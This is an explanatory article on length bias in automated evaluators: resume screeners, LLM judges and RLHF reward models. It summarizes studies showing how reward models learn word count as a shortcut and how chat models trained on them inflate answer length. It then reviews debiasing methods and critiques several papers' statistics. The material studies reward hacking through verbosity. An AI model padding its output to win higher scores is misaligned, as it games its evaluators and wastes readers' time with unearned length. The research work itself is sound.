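# Length bias in language-model evaluators and resume screeners

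## What length bias is and how automated evaluators score documents

Length bias is the effect of a document's length on an evaluator's score when the document's relevant content stays the same. Automated evaluators include language models that grade answers and essays, models that guide the training of other models, and software that employers use to sort job applications. People often say that these systems favour longer documents regardless of content. This is hard to check from scores alone, because longer documents usually contain more relevant content.

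Suppose two versions of a resume, one of 400 words and one of 800, state the same facts about employers, dates, degrees and results. The short version has "Managed a payroll team of six; cut errors by a third", and the long one has "In this role I was responsible for managing a payroll team of six, and I succeeded in reducing errors by a third". Should a screener, meaning any automated system that scores, ranks or filters job applications, score them differently?

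A score meant to measure qualifications should be the same for both versions of the resume, because the applicant has done the same things in each. An employer hiring an editor may care about concision and treat the wordy version as evidence about the applicant, but concise writing is then one of the qualifications and can be listed in the criteria. For most jobs, the extra 400 words are padding, meaning text that makes a document longer without adding relevant facts.

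Whether a detail is relevant depends on the job. Suppose the long version also mentioned that the six staff worked in three countries. That is a further qualification for a job in international payroll, so a higher score for it would not be bias, but it is probably padding for a warehouse job. This is one reason why lengthening a real resume without adding content is harder than it sounds.

Under this definition, length bias can go in either direction. A screener that gives the 800-word version 72 points and the 400-word version 68 has a bias towards length. If the scores were reversed, it would have a bias towards brevity. Tests of language-model judges have found both. The bias can also vary with length, so a system could reward an increase from 200 words to 400 and penalise one from 800 to 1,600.

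### Three routes from length to score

A length correlation is an observed association between length and score, and it is much easier to find than a length bias. Kickresume, which sells a resume-building tool, analysed 2,133,734 resumes created on its platform in 2025 and found a median length of 365 words. In its earlier analysis of resumes from successful candidates, the median was 443 words, about a fifth more. This difference does not show that longer resumes win jobs.

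Longer documents can do better for three reasons, and only the first is length bias. The evaluator may respond to length itself, as it would if an 800-word payroll resume outscored a 400-word version with the same content. The extra words may add relevant content, such as a certificate that the applicant had left out of a shorter draft. Stronger candidates may also have more to write, since fifteen years of suitable experience take up more room than two and also earn a higher score.

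The routes through content and through candidate strength overlap, since a screener knows a candidate's strengths only from the resume. In the certificate example, one applicant decides to include more, whereas the long-career example compares applicants who have different amounts to include. Content and candidate strength are both confounds, meaning that each changes along with length and could itself explain a change in score.

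An invented example shows how far correlation and bias can come apart. Three applicants have three, six and nine relevant qualifications, and their resumes run to 300, 500 and 700 words. A screener computes:

score = 2 × (number of qualifications) − (number of words ÷ 100)

The applicants get 3, 7 and 11 points, and their scores rise with resume length in a perfect correlation. Yet this screener penalises length, since it would score the 800-word version of the payroll resume four points below the 400-word version. Among these applicants, each additional word goes with 0.015 of a qualification, which adds 0.03 points, while the screener subtracts 0.01 points for the word itself. Anyone who plotted score against length would therefore see a gain of 0.02 points per word and get the direction of the bias wrong.

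The gap in the Kickresume figures could come from any of the three routes, or from none of them. The figures compare successful candidates with everyone who made a resume on the platform in 2025, not with candidates employers rejected for the same jobs. Successful candidates may have had longer careers. People presumably made many of the hiring decisions, so even a real preference for longer resumes may not have come from the software.

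### What goes in and what number comes out

Employers commonly store and sort applications in an applicant tracking system, or ATS. The software has to extract text from an applicant's file before it can score it, and the extraction can go wrong. Kickresume ran its templates through three extraction programs and classed those that the programs handled accurately as "ATS-friendly". Nearly 62% of about 420,000 downloaded resumes used such a template. For an evaluator that works on extracted text, length is the number of words or tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Applicants and recruiters tend to think of length in pages, which also depends on font and layout.

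A judge is a language model prompted to score a text or to choose the better of two. The prompt contains instructions, usually some criteria, and the text to be scored; in hiring, it would contain the job description and the resume. The model outputs text, such as a "7" on a scale from 1 to 10 or the letter of the better document, and a program turns this into a score or a choice. A judge can also give reasons for its score, but they may not match what actually influenced the score.

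A reward model gives a bare number. Developers train it on preference comparisons, in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers to the same request, and they then use its numbers to train or rank other models. The input is a request together with one answer. The number has no natural scale, and only the difference between two answers to the same request has a meaning. In the standard formulation, if answer A gets the number a and answer B gets the number b, the estimated probability that a rater would prefer A is

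1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. So if padding added one point to an answer's score, the padded answer would be favored by almost three to one over an equally good answer without padding.

Automated essay graders have a longer history than language-model evaluators or resume screeners. They take a student's essay, often with the assignment, and output a mark on the scale that human raters use, such as 1 to 6. Traditional systems measure features of the text, such as grammatical errors, range of vocabulary, and sometimes word count, and combine them using the weights that best reproduce human marks. Some newer systems give the essay and a scoring guide to a language model, which makes them a kind of language-model evaluator.

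A keyword ranker scores a document by the words it shares with a query. In hiring, the query is the job description or a list of terms a recruiter has taken from it. Each match adds to the score. Common formulas give more weight to a rare term such as "actuarial" than to an ordinary one such as "team", and add less for each repetition of the same term. The total is useful only for ranking documents against one another.

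An embedding ranker does not need exact matches. A neural network turns the job description into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and turns each resume into another vector of the same size, in such a way that texts with similar meanings should end up close together. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cosine(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

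Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest when the vectors point the same way. The formula divides out the length of the vectors, not the length of the documents. A 400-word resume and an 800-word resume both become vectors with the same number of values, but the values can differ.

A resume screener may use any of these evaluators, or several in sequence, such as a keyword ranker to narrow the pool and a judge to evaluate the remaining resumes. The claim that "the algorithm prefers long resumes" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the algorithm.

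### Single and pairwise scoring

Single scoring rates each document alone, while pairwise scoring puts two documents into one prompt and has the judge pick the better one. For 100 applicants, single scoring takes 100 ratings, and on a ten-point scale many applicants must tie. Comparing every pair of applicants takes 4,950 prompts, but it forces a choice between resumes that might both have received a 7. It also puts long and short documents in the same prompt, so the judge can compare their lengths directly, which it can't do in single scoring.

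With single scoring, a tester measures length bias by subtracting the short version's score from the long version's. With pairwise scoring, the tester uses the long version's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. When the two versions state the same facts, a win rate of 50% is no sign of bias, 70% points to a bias towards length, and 30% to a bias towards brevity. The tester should show every pair in both orders, in case the judge favours whichever document comes first. Some studies report a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the presentation of the documents changes. This is less informative here because it doesn't show whether the longer versions gained or lost.

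### Why resume length matters to applicants and employers

Applicants have to decide whether to write a second page, and resumes have been getting longer. Bramwell (2026), in *The Modern Resume is Getting Longer, More Personal, and More AI-Focused*, reported in October that resume length had increased 58% since 2020. LiveCareer, another resume-building company, compared resumes from 2018 and 2023. The average rose 61%, from 312 words to 503, and the median rose 72%, from 230 to 396. LiveCareer concluded that length had "nearly doubled", which overstates both increases. Both companies found that resumes got longer, but over different periods, so the 58% and 61% figures do not confirm each other.

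The length of a typical resume today is less clear. Kickresume's 2025 median of 365 words is lower than LiveCareer's 2023 median, even though Kickresume raised its median by counting only resumes of more than 200 words. The two analyses presumably drew on different groups of people, and neither group may represent all applicants. In a survey by Novorésumé, another resume-building company, 51.2% of American workers had a resume of one page or less. That is consistent with *More Pages, Less Confidence*, a 2026 report by the job site Monster, which surveyed 1,001 US job seekers and found that 49% had a resume longer than one page.

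Some of the added text may well be padding. Kickresume found an introductory summary in 84% of its 2025 resumes, but a summary or statement of objectives in only 37% of those in its 2022 analysis. A summary that repeats the work history below it adds words but no facts. More than a quarter of the resumes also listed over ten skills. It is harder to tell whether these lists are padding, because a listed skill might be a new fact, a repetition, or a term the applicant copied from the job advertisement.

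Applicants seem to be writing with software in mind. In the Monster survey, 77% of job seekers worried that a filter would remove their resume before a person saw it, according to HR Dive, which linked the longer resumes to concern about applicant tracking systems. Fortune (2024) cited a report by Criteria, a company that tests job applicants, in which 53% of recruiters expected two pages and 43% expected one. Criteria's chief executive, Josh Millet, took this as tacit confirmation that the industry was using AI to sift applications, reasoning that nobody in human resources wants to read longer resumes. His inference is plausible, but recruiters could also expect two pages because that is what they now receive. Neither survey measured how any screener responds to length.

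Writing for the software can also backfire with human readers. According to Resume Genius, 54% of hiring managers expected a two-page resume, and 43% said they do not read resumes longer than two pages. An applicant who adds a third page to satisfy a screener risks losing the hiring manager who reads the resumes that pass, and the extra page may not help with the screener either.

Employers have their own reasons to care, including trust and the amount of reading. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reported that AI interviews, automatic rejections and ghost jobs (advertised vacancies that the employer doesn't mean to fill) were eroding trust in the job hunt. If a vacancy draws 300 applications, the resumes total 120,000 words at 400 words each, or 240,000 at 800. That volume gives employers a strong incentive to let software do the first reading.

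When 300 people apply for one job, even a small length bias can decide who gets an interview. Suppose a recruiter reads only the top 20 resumes and the scores around the cut-off are close. A two-point bonus for padding could then lift someone from thirtieth place into the top 20 and push out a candidate with a better record. The recruiter could not detect this from the ranking alone, because long resumes may also cluster near the top without length bias, if stronger candidates have more to write.

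## How training can teach a model to prefer longer text

Developers train most chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters pick the longer answer more often, for whatever reason, the later steps can amplify that tendency.

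### How a surplus of longer winners becomes a shortcut

For each comparison, the reward model gives both answers a number r, and training adjusts the model to lower this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), the formula given earlier for turning a lead in score into a probability. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if the rejected answer does. The loss formula doesn't include length, so length can only affect training through the data.

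Suppose raters have made 100 comparisons and the longer answer won 66 of them. A reward model that cannot yet tell good content from bad gives both answers the same number, for a loss of 0.693 on every pair. Now let it add a bonus of d points to whichever answer is longer. The average loss becomes

−0.66 × log sigmoid(d) − 0.34 × log sigmoid(−d)

At d = 0, each of the 66 pairs with a longer winner pushes the bonus up as strongly as each of the other 34 pushes it down, so the bonus grows. The average loss is lowest, at 0.641, when sigmoid(d) equals 0.66, which happens at a bonus of 0.66 points (the matching numbers are a coincidence). If the longer text had won 50 of the 100 pairs, the best bonus would have been zero.

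The raters in this example may not have cared about length. Perhaps the longer answers in those 66 pairs were more useful, and the raters judged only usefulness. A reward model that could recognise usefulness would not need the length bonus, but counting words is much easier than checking an argument. Once the model has learned the bonus, it gives it to padded answers too, and predicts a 66% chance that a rater would prefer the padded version to the original.

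In real preference data, the preferred answer is more often the longer one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often this happened in three datasets. The share was 55.7% in WebGPT, where human raters compared answers to open questions, and 59.6% in a set of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where users' votes decided the winner. It was 63.1% in RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model was instructed to write good and bad answers and no person chose between them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, found a higher share in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked, where the chosen answer was longer in 66% of test pairs. They attribute the tendency towards verbosity largely to raters' preference for longer answers. The 66% figure is not enough to establish that, because the longer answers may also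 have been better.

Researchers had noticed the effect on chat models earlier. Singhal and colleagues list several studies in which outputs grew longer after RLHF, including the 2020 experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on human comparisons of summaries. Most of these studies dismissed the growth as a side effect of the training algorithm.

A small surplus can produce a strong dependence on length. WebGPT had the smallest surplus of the three datasets, yet its reward model had the highest correlation between length and reward, 0.72 among answers to the same question. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions for each training pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs the two scores stayed close, so the models never learned to tell the answers apart. When the models were confident, they usually favored the longer answer,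 both when they were right and when they were wrong. A minority of easy pairs thus seems to have had a disproportionate influence.

One remedy is to balance the training data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this removed the positive correlation between length and reward, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing worked best on Stack Exchange, where the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. A chat model trained with the reward model from the balanced Stack Exchange data wrote shorter answers than before RLHF and still beat the standard version in 57% of comparisons.

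### How much of the training gain was length

In the third step, the chat model writes answers and training changes it to raise the average of

r(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) ÷ p_start(answer))

where p_start and p_new are the probabilities of that answer before and after training. The second term penalises drifting away from the starting model, and β sets how severely. At the theoretical optimum, a lead of d points in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by e^(d ÷ β). With β at 0.2, the 0.66-point bonus would make the padded answer about 27 times as likely, relative to the concise one, as it was before training. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how a modest preference among raters can become a strong habit in a chat model.

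Singhal and colleagues measured this step on models with seven billion parameters. After RLHF, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the reward before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The rest came from answers moving into longer bands. The Stack Exchange answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the maximum length before training.

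The researchers then replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, which peaked at a target number of tokens. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. On WebGPT, the chat model trained on the learned reward won 58% of comparisons and the one trained on length won 56%. The figures were 58% and 59% on Stack Exchange, and 63% and 64% on RLCD. By this measure, a reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences.

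The annotators do not seem to have judged answers by length alone. The researchers took eight answers to each prompt from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so its training must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from filling space with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, although the answers were longer. The annotators were language models and may have had length biases of their own, so the win rates are weaker evidence than the comparison within length bands, which does not depend on the annotators.

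### Attempts to take length out of the reward

ODIN splits the reward into a quality term and a length term. Their sum enters the preference loss, and a second loss shapes the two terms:

|correlation(quality term, length)| − correlation(length term, length)

One loss moves the length signal out of the quality term and into the length term. Another keeps the two sets of weights at right angles, so that they draw on different features of the text. The developers then discard the length term and train the chat model on the quality term alone.

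On OpenAssistant test pairs, an ordinary reward model agreed with the raters 86.8% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 39.3% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. For ODIN, the figures were 82.4% and 45.4%. The gap narrowed from 47.5 points to 37, but when raters chose the shorter answer, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. One possible reason is that the second loss removes correlation with length across a batch of answers to different requests, whereas a rater compares two answers to the same request. In principle, if longer answers are better on average, a quality term that may not correlate with length cannot reflect that. In practice, the chat models improved, as judged by eight students who compared answers of similar average length and preferred those from the ODIN-trained models.

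Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, changed the training data instead. They treat content and length as two causes of the text that the reward model scores. Content and length vary together in natural answers, so they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to change one at a time. It either added or removed filler until an answer was as long as the one it was compared with, keeping the meaning the same, or removed or altered details while keeping the length the same.

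The researchers first use the rewrites to identify length-biased pairs. A pair counts as biased if more than half of the rewrites that change only length reverse the reward model's choice. By this measure, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were biased. This percentage does not apply to preference data in general, because the researchers had selected pairs in which the longer answer had won.

The rewritten answers also serve as new training data. Suppose the reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, but scores B higher once A has been cut to the same length. The researchers then add B and the shortened A as a training pair, with B as the winner. They also pair A with a degraded version of equal length, with A as the winner. No rater confirms that B is better than the shortened A, and the model's ranking could also have reversed because the shortening removed some of A's content.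 A classifier that checked whether the rewrites kept their meaning passed about 99% of them, so either the rewriting was very good or the check was lenient.

Kim and colleagues tested the retrained model on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chat models, using only those in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which removes a strong bias towards length but is only about as good as random guessing. On RewardBench, a general test for reward models, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, also about chance. On these numbers alone, the retrained model might have stopped favouring longer answers without getting any better at judging quality.

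The chat models trained on these rewards did better than that suggests. With the original reward model, the chat model beat a Llama 2 chat model in 28.5% of comparisons. With the retrained one, it won 32.6%, and its answers were 45% shorter. A reward with no information about quality is unlikely to have produced these results. With the researchers' own version of ODIN, the chat model won only 11.3%. However, its answers were half as long as with the original reward model, whereas Chen and colleagues had compared models at similar lengths.

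*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a later causal method that also separates features that should affect the reward from those that should not. On mathematical answers, the method's rewards varied less with length than those of strong alternatives.

### Some newer reward models penalise long answers

By 2026 developers had been selecting training data to counter length bias for some time, and the bias had partly reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, where a solution can be lengthened while its answer stays correct. One was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other four ranked near the top of current rankings. For each problem, the researchers generated 100 solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct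 and drew one correct and one incorrect solution. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution to be at least two or three times longer.

The incorrect solution is the same in both conditions and averages 184 words. The correct solution is about as long in the concise condition, averaging 171 words, but averages 477 words in the verbose condition. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the correct solution gets the higher score. Since only the correct solution differs in length between conditions, a bias towards length raises accuracy in the verbose condition and a bias towards brevity lowers it.

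The first two columns of figures give the accuracy of the unmodified reward models. The last two give their accuracy after the researchers removed a length direction, as explained below.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Concise, direction removed | Verbose, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
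| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were equally long. Its score of 83.7% when the correct solution was verbose therefore reflects a preference for long text, and it would presumably have done badly if the researchers had padded the incorrect solutions instead. The four newer models scored 7.5 to 25 points lower when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. They also cite *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, in which Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) observed that existing corrections for length bias often go too far and proposed an adaptive one that weighs length against accuracy.

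Some of the drop may be a reaction to the quality of the verbose solutions. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and additional context, so these solutions contain more than padding. The rewriter was a fairly weak model, and it could have added clumsy or mistaken steps that a reward model might mark down, even though the final answer stayed the same.

The same newer models give higher rewards to longer answers in other material. On RewardBench 2, a broad set of requests and answers, reward and length were positively correlated for all five models, at 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. This is compatible with a bias towards brevity if longer answers in that benchmark tend to be better. The invented screener in the previous section likewise gave higher scores to longer resumes even though it subtracted points for every word. Or the bias may be limited to mathematics,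 or to rewrites of this kind.

To reduce the bias, Fein and colleagues edited the models' internal representation of the text. Before a reward model outputs its number, it has turned the request and answer into a long vector h. The researchers averaged h over verbose correct solutions and again over concise ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the difference to a vector p of length one. They then replaced each h with

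h − (p · h) p

which removes whatever part of h points along p. If h were (3, 4) and p were (0, 1), the result would be (3, 0). The model computes its reward from what is left.

The edit lowered DeBERTa's accuracy in the verbose condition to 46.6%, the same level as on concise solutions, where it was guessing. It raised three newer models' accuracy in that condition by 8 to 19 points and hardly changed their results on concise solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B's 2-point gain was not statistically significant. So a single direction seems to account for much of the effect in most of these models. It is less certain what that direction represents, because it reflects everything the rewriting changed consistently, including tone and the amount of explanation.

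The edit did little harm on other tests. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8% on average. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The newer models' scores barely changed, perhaps because solutions to one problem rarely differ in length as much as the rewrites did.

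A different fix is to subtract points for length while training the chat model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues did this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), using the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and a three-billion-parameter chat model. As they increased the penalty, average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The chat model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and that reward models already favour answers that sound sure.

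Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can tell whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it to another trait. That requires looking at what a chat model writes after training on the corrected reward, and at more traits than length. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they surveyed reported enough to rule out a move. (Another approach, correcting a finished reward model's scores by regression, belongs with the statistical adjustments later on.)

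### From reward models to judges

Chat models were still writing more than necessary at the end of 2025. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. They include factual questions such as who wrote *1984*, requests for a single line of code, and unclear messages that call only for a brief clarifying question. The score for each response is the number of characters beyond a minimal answer, and a model's index is the average of its median scores on the three kinds of prompt. Among 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest index, at 23 characters. GPT-5.2, one of the newest, had the ninth lowest, at 87.

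Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation between release date and index was only 0.21, which could easily be chance with only 57 models of known date. YapBench also does not test why models write too much. Preference training is one possible cause, but GPT-3.5 Turbo also went through preference training and was the tersest model tested.

A chat model that writes long answers may or may not prefer long text when it acts as a judge. RLHF rewards the model for the answers it writes, and none of the three steps rewards it for how it judges someone else's text. A judge would inherit the reward model's preference only if training on what to write also affected what it approves of. This carryover is a hypothesis, and Fein and colleagues say they did not examine how far chat models pick up the biases of their reward models.

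Borisov and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Chiang and Lee that fit the hypothesis. In them, GPT-4, acting as a judge, systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones. The next section covers such measurements in detail. But a judge could favour long text without having inherited the preference. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects judges' verdicts through the amount of information a response carries. A judge may also have learned from ordinary human writing that careful work tends to be long. A judge's bias can also pass to reward models, since some developers use language models to label the comparisons on which reward models train.

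A chat model that inherited a reward model's preferences would not always favour longer text. If it took on the preferences of the newer reward models in the table, it would mark down verbose solutions, at least in mathematics. A direct test would train one copy of a chat model with a reward model that favours long answers, and another copy with one that favours short answers. The original model and both copies would then judge pairs of texts with the same content but different lengths. If judges inherit the preference, the first copy should favour longer text more than the original model does, and the second should favour it less.

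## Tests of length preference in language-model judges

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language-model judges prefer longer text by giving them answers or summaries of different lengths. Some judges strongly preferred padded answers, others slightly preferred shorter ones, and one large study found almost no relation between length and verdict. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers produced the texts and what they counted as a preference.

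### Early tests

Zheng and colleagues ran one of the first tests in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the repetitive answer to the original answer. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91%), while GPT-4 failed on two (9%).

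Repeating a list is an obvious fault, so a judge that fails this test must either have a strong preference for length or read very carelessly. GPT-4's good result doesn't rule out a weaker bias, because a judge could reject an answer that repeats a whole list and still reward one that spreads its repetition over several fluent paragraphs.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with people's and found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. The human choices roughly indicate how often the longer answer is better. But if people also favour length for its own sake, the comparison understates GPT-4's bias.

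### Padded answers and shortened answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on text that a model had deliberately lengthened. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and then an expansion that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. A judge could choose either answer or call a tie, and its score is

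(share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer) − (share in which it chose the shorter one)

A score of +0.40 could mean that the judge chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs and the shorter one in 30%, or that it chose the longer answer in 55%, the shorter one in 15%, and declared a tie in the other 30%.

As a control, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each off at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of its length. The full answer contains material that the shortened one lacks, so a competent judge should prefer it.

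The table gives the expansion scores under three prompts, explained below, and the share of control pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer under the basic prompt.

| Judge | Expansion score, basic prompt | Expansion score, step-by-step prompt | Expansion score, combined prompt | Chose complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
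| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

The control matters most for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A score near zero on the expansions could mean that a judge recognizes padding, or that it can't tell the answers apart and picks at random. Claude's negative score could also reflect a general preference for short answers. But both judges almost always chose the complete answer in the control, which doesn't fit with either random picking or a general preference for short answers.

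For the other three judges, the control is less conclusive, because a judge that always picked the longer text would also choose the complete answer every time. Comparing the strength of the two preferences is more informative. The expansions were on average 2.8 times as long as the short answers, and the complete answers were 2.7 times as long as the cut ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the complete answer in every control pair but the longer answer in at most 70% of the expansion pairs, so it evidently responded to content as well as length.

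With only fifty pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs and GPT-4o's −0.04 a difference of two. If a judge called no ties, its score would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.25 to 0.28 (ties would make it smaller). The scores for Claude and GPT-4o are therefore not clearly different from zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24 is borderline. The evidence for a length preference is strongest for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

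The expansions also varied more than the averages suggest, and 16 of the 50 were shorter than the answers they were supposed to expand. Soumik kept these pairs and counted how often the judge chose the text that was actually longer, which in these 16 pairs was the original answer. One of the paper's main claims is that all the models prefer concise answers, but its own scores contradict this. The claim seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that used an answer's position in the prompt instead of its length.

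Formatting is another possible confound. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred headings, bullet points and bold type to plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. If the expansions had more formatting than the short answers, part of the apparent preference for length would be a preference for formatting.

Soumik compared nine strategies for making judges less biased. The step-by-step prompt requires the judge to write an analysis before its verdict. The combined prompt adds a rubric of five criteria and runs each comparison in both orders, recording a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Each of these prompts raised the expansion score of four of the five judges. Some changes were tiny (the step-by-step prompt shifted Llama's margin by one pair), but GPT-4o went from near neutral to a clear preference for longer text.

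The combined prompt nevertheless brought some judges closer to human opinion. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers, it raised Claude's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%. A correction can therefore improve a judge overall while making its length bias worse. This may be because the people who labelled MT-Bench also preferred longer answers, so a judge that shares this preference agrees with them more often. None of the strategies reduced the preference for length across all five judges.

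### A correlation close to zero

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, the newest from March 2026. To test length preference, they used 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Chat models had written the answers in response to ordinary questions, and nobody had lengthened or shortened them. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders.

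For each pair, the researchers subtract the length of answer B from the length of answer A. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between these differences and the verdicts, a measure they take from work on length-controlled win rates (a statistical correction explained in a later section). If a win for A counts as 1 and a win for B as 0, the correlation is positive when longer answers tend to win and about zero when length has no linear relation to winning.

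The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and all but three judges had correlations below 0.005. Norman and colleagues conclude that people who validate judges no longer need to treat length bias as a main concern, at least for standard pairwise prompts. They caution that they used a single prompt and suppressed the reasoning that several of the models would normally do before answering.

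This is a length correlation, so a value near zero indicates an unbiased judge only if the longer answers in MT-Bench are no better than the shorter ones. If the longer answers are better, a value near zero would suggest that the judge penalizes length.

The correlations are also suspiciously close together. Even if the verdicts were unrelated to length, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 pairs. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so their chance deviations should partly coincide, but they disagreed often enough that their correlations should still differ by more than a few thousandths.

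An error in combining the two orders could produce such numbers. When two answers swap places, the difference in length changes sign, and so does the verdict of a consistent judge. If a program reversed one but not the other, the results from the two orders would cancel out and the correlation would be close to zero, whatever length the judge preferred. Others will be able to check this possibility if Norman and colleagues release every verdict, as they plan to.

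### Summaries before and after a word budget

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, calculated a similar correlation and got about 0.25. Four openly available models each summarised 200 science articles from The Guardian, aiming for a tenth of the article's length. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries of the same article, in both orders, and had to choose a winner each time. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs.

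The researchers then enforced the word budget with a loop. A program counted the words in each draft. If the count was more than 10% off the target, the program sent the model both numbers, and the model wrote a new draft. After five failed attempts, the loop started a fresh conversation with a lower stated limit, because a model that overshot the lower limit might land on the true target. Only 4 of the 800 summaries still missed the target after 100 attempts, none by more than 17%.

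With the budget in force, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs and the correlation fell to 0.16. The average gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. The number of attempts a summary needed was almost unrelated to how well it did, so repeated rewriting does not seem to have helped or harmed the summaries much.

The drop from 74% to 57% probably reflects differences in quality as well as any length bias, because the drafts that missed the budget were mostly too short. The typical first draft from one model, GLM-4.5-Air, reached only 23% of its target length. A full-length summary of the same article will usually cover more of it and be better.

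When a draft was too short, the loop's feedback prompted the model to add more important details. The loop therefore evened out the amount of information as well as the number of words, and the drop in the longer summary's win rate combines both effects.

The remaining 57% is hard to interpret as length bias either, since a judge is unlikely to notice a difference of one word. Perhaps the extra word or two carried a fact, or the models that used more of their budget also wrote better summaries. Equal length did not guarantee equal content. In a later experiment, judges compared the length-matched summaries on separate criteria and could call a tie. Reversing their order changed the verdict on informativeness in 43% of comparisons in the median setting, but on fluency in only 4%.

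A word budget suits a benchmark because the tester can have models write their answers again. It is less suitable for a resume screener, which would be scoring text the applicant did not write. An employer can set a word limit in advance, but applicants will still differ in how much they fit into it.

### Why the results disagree

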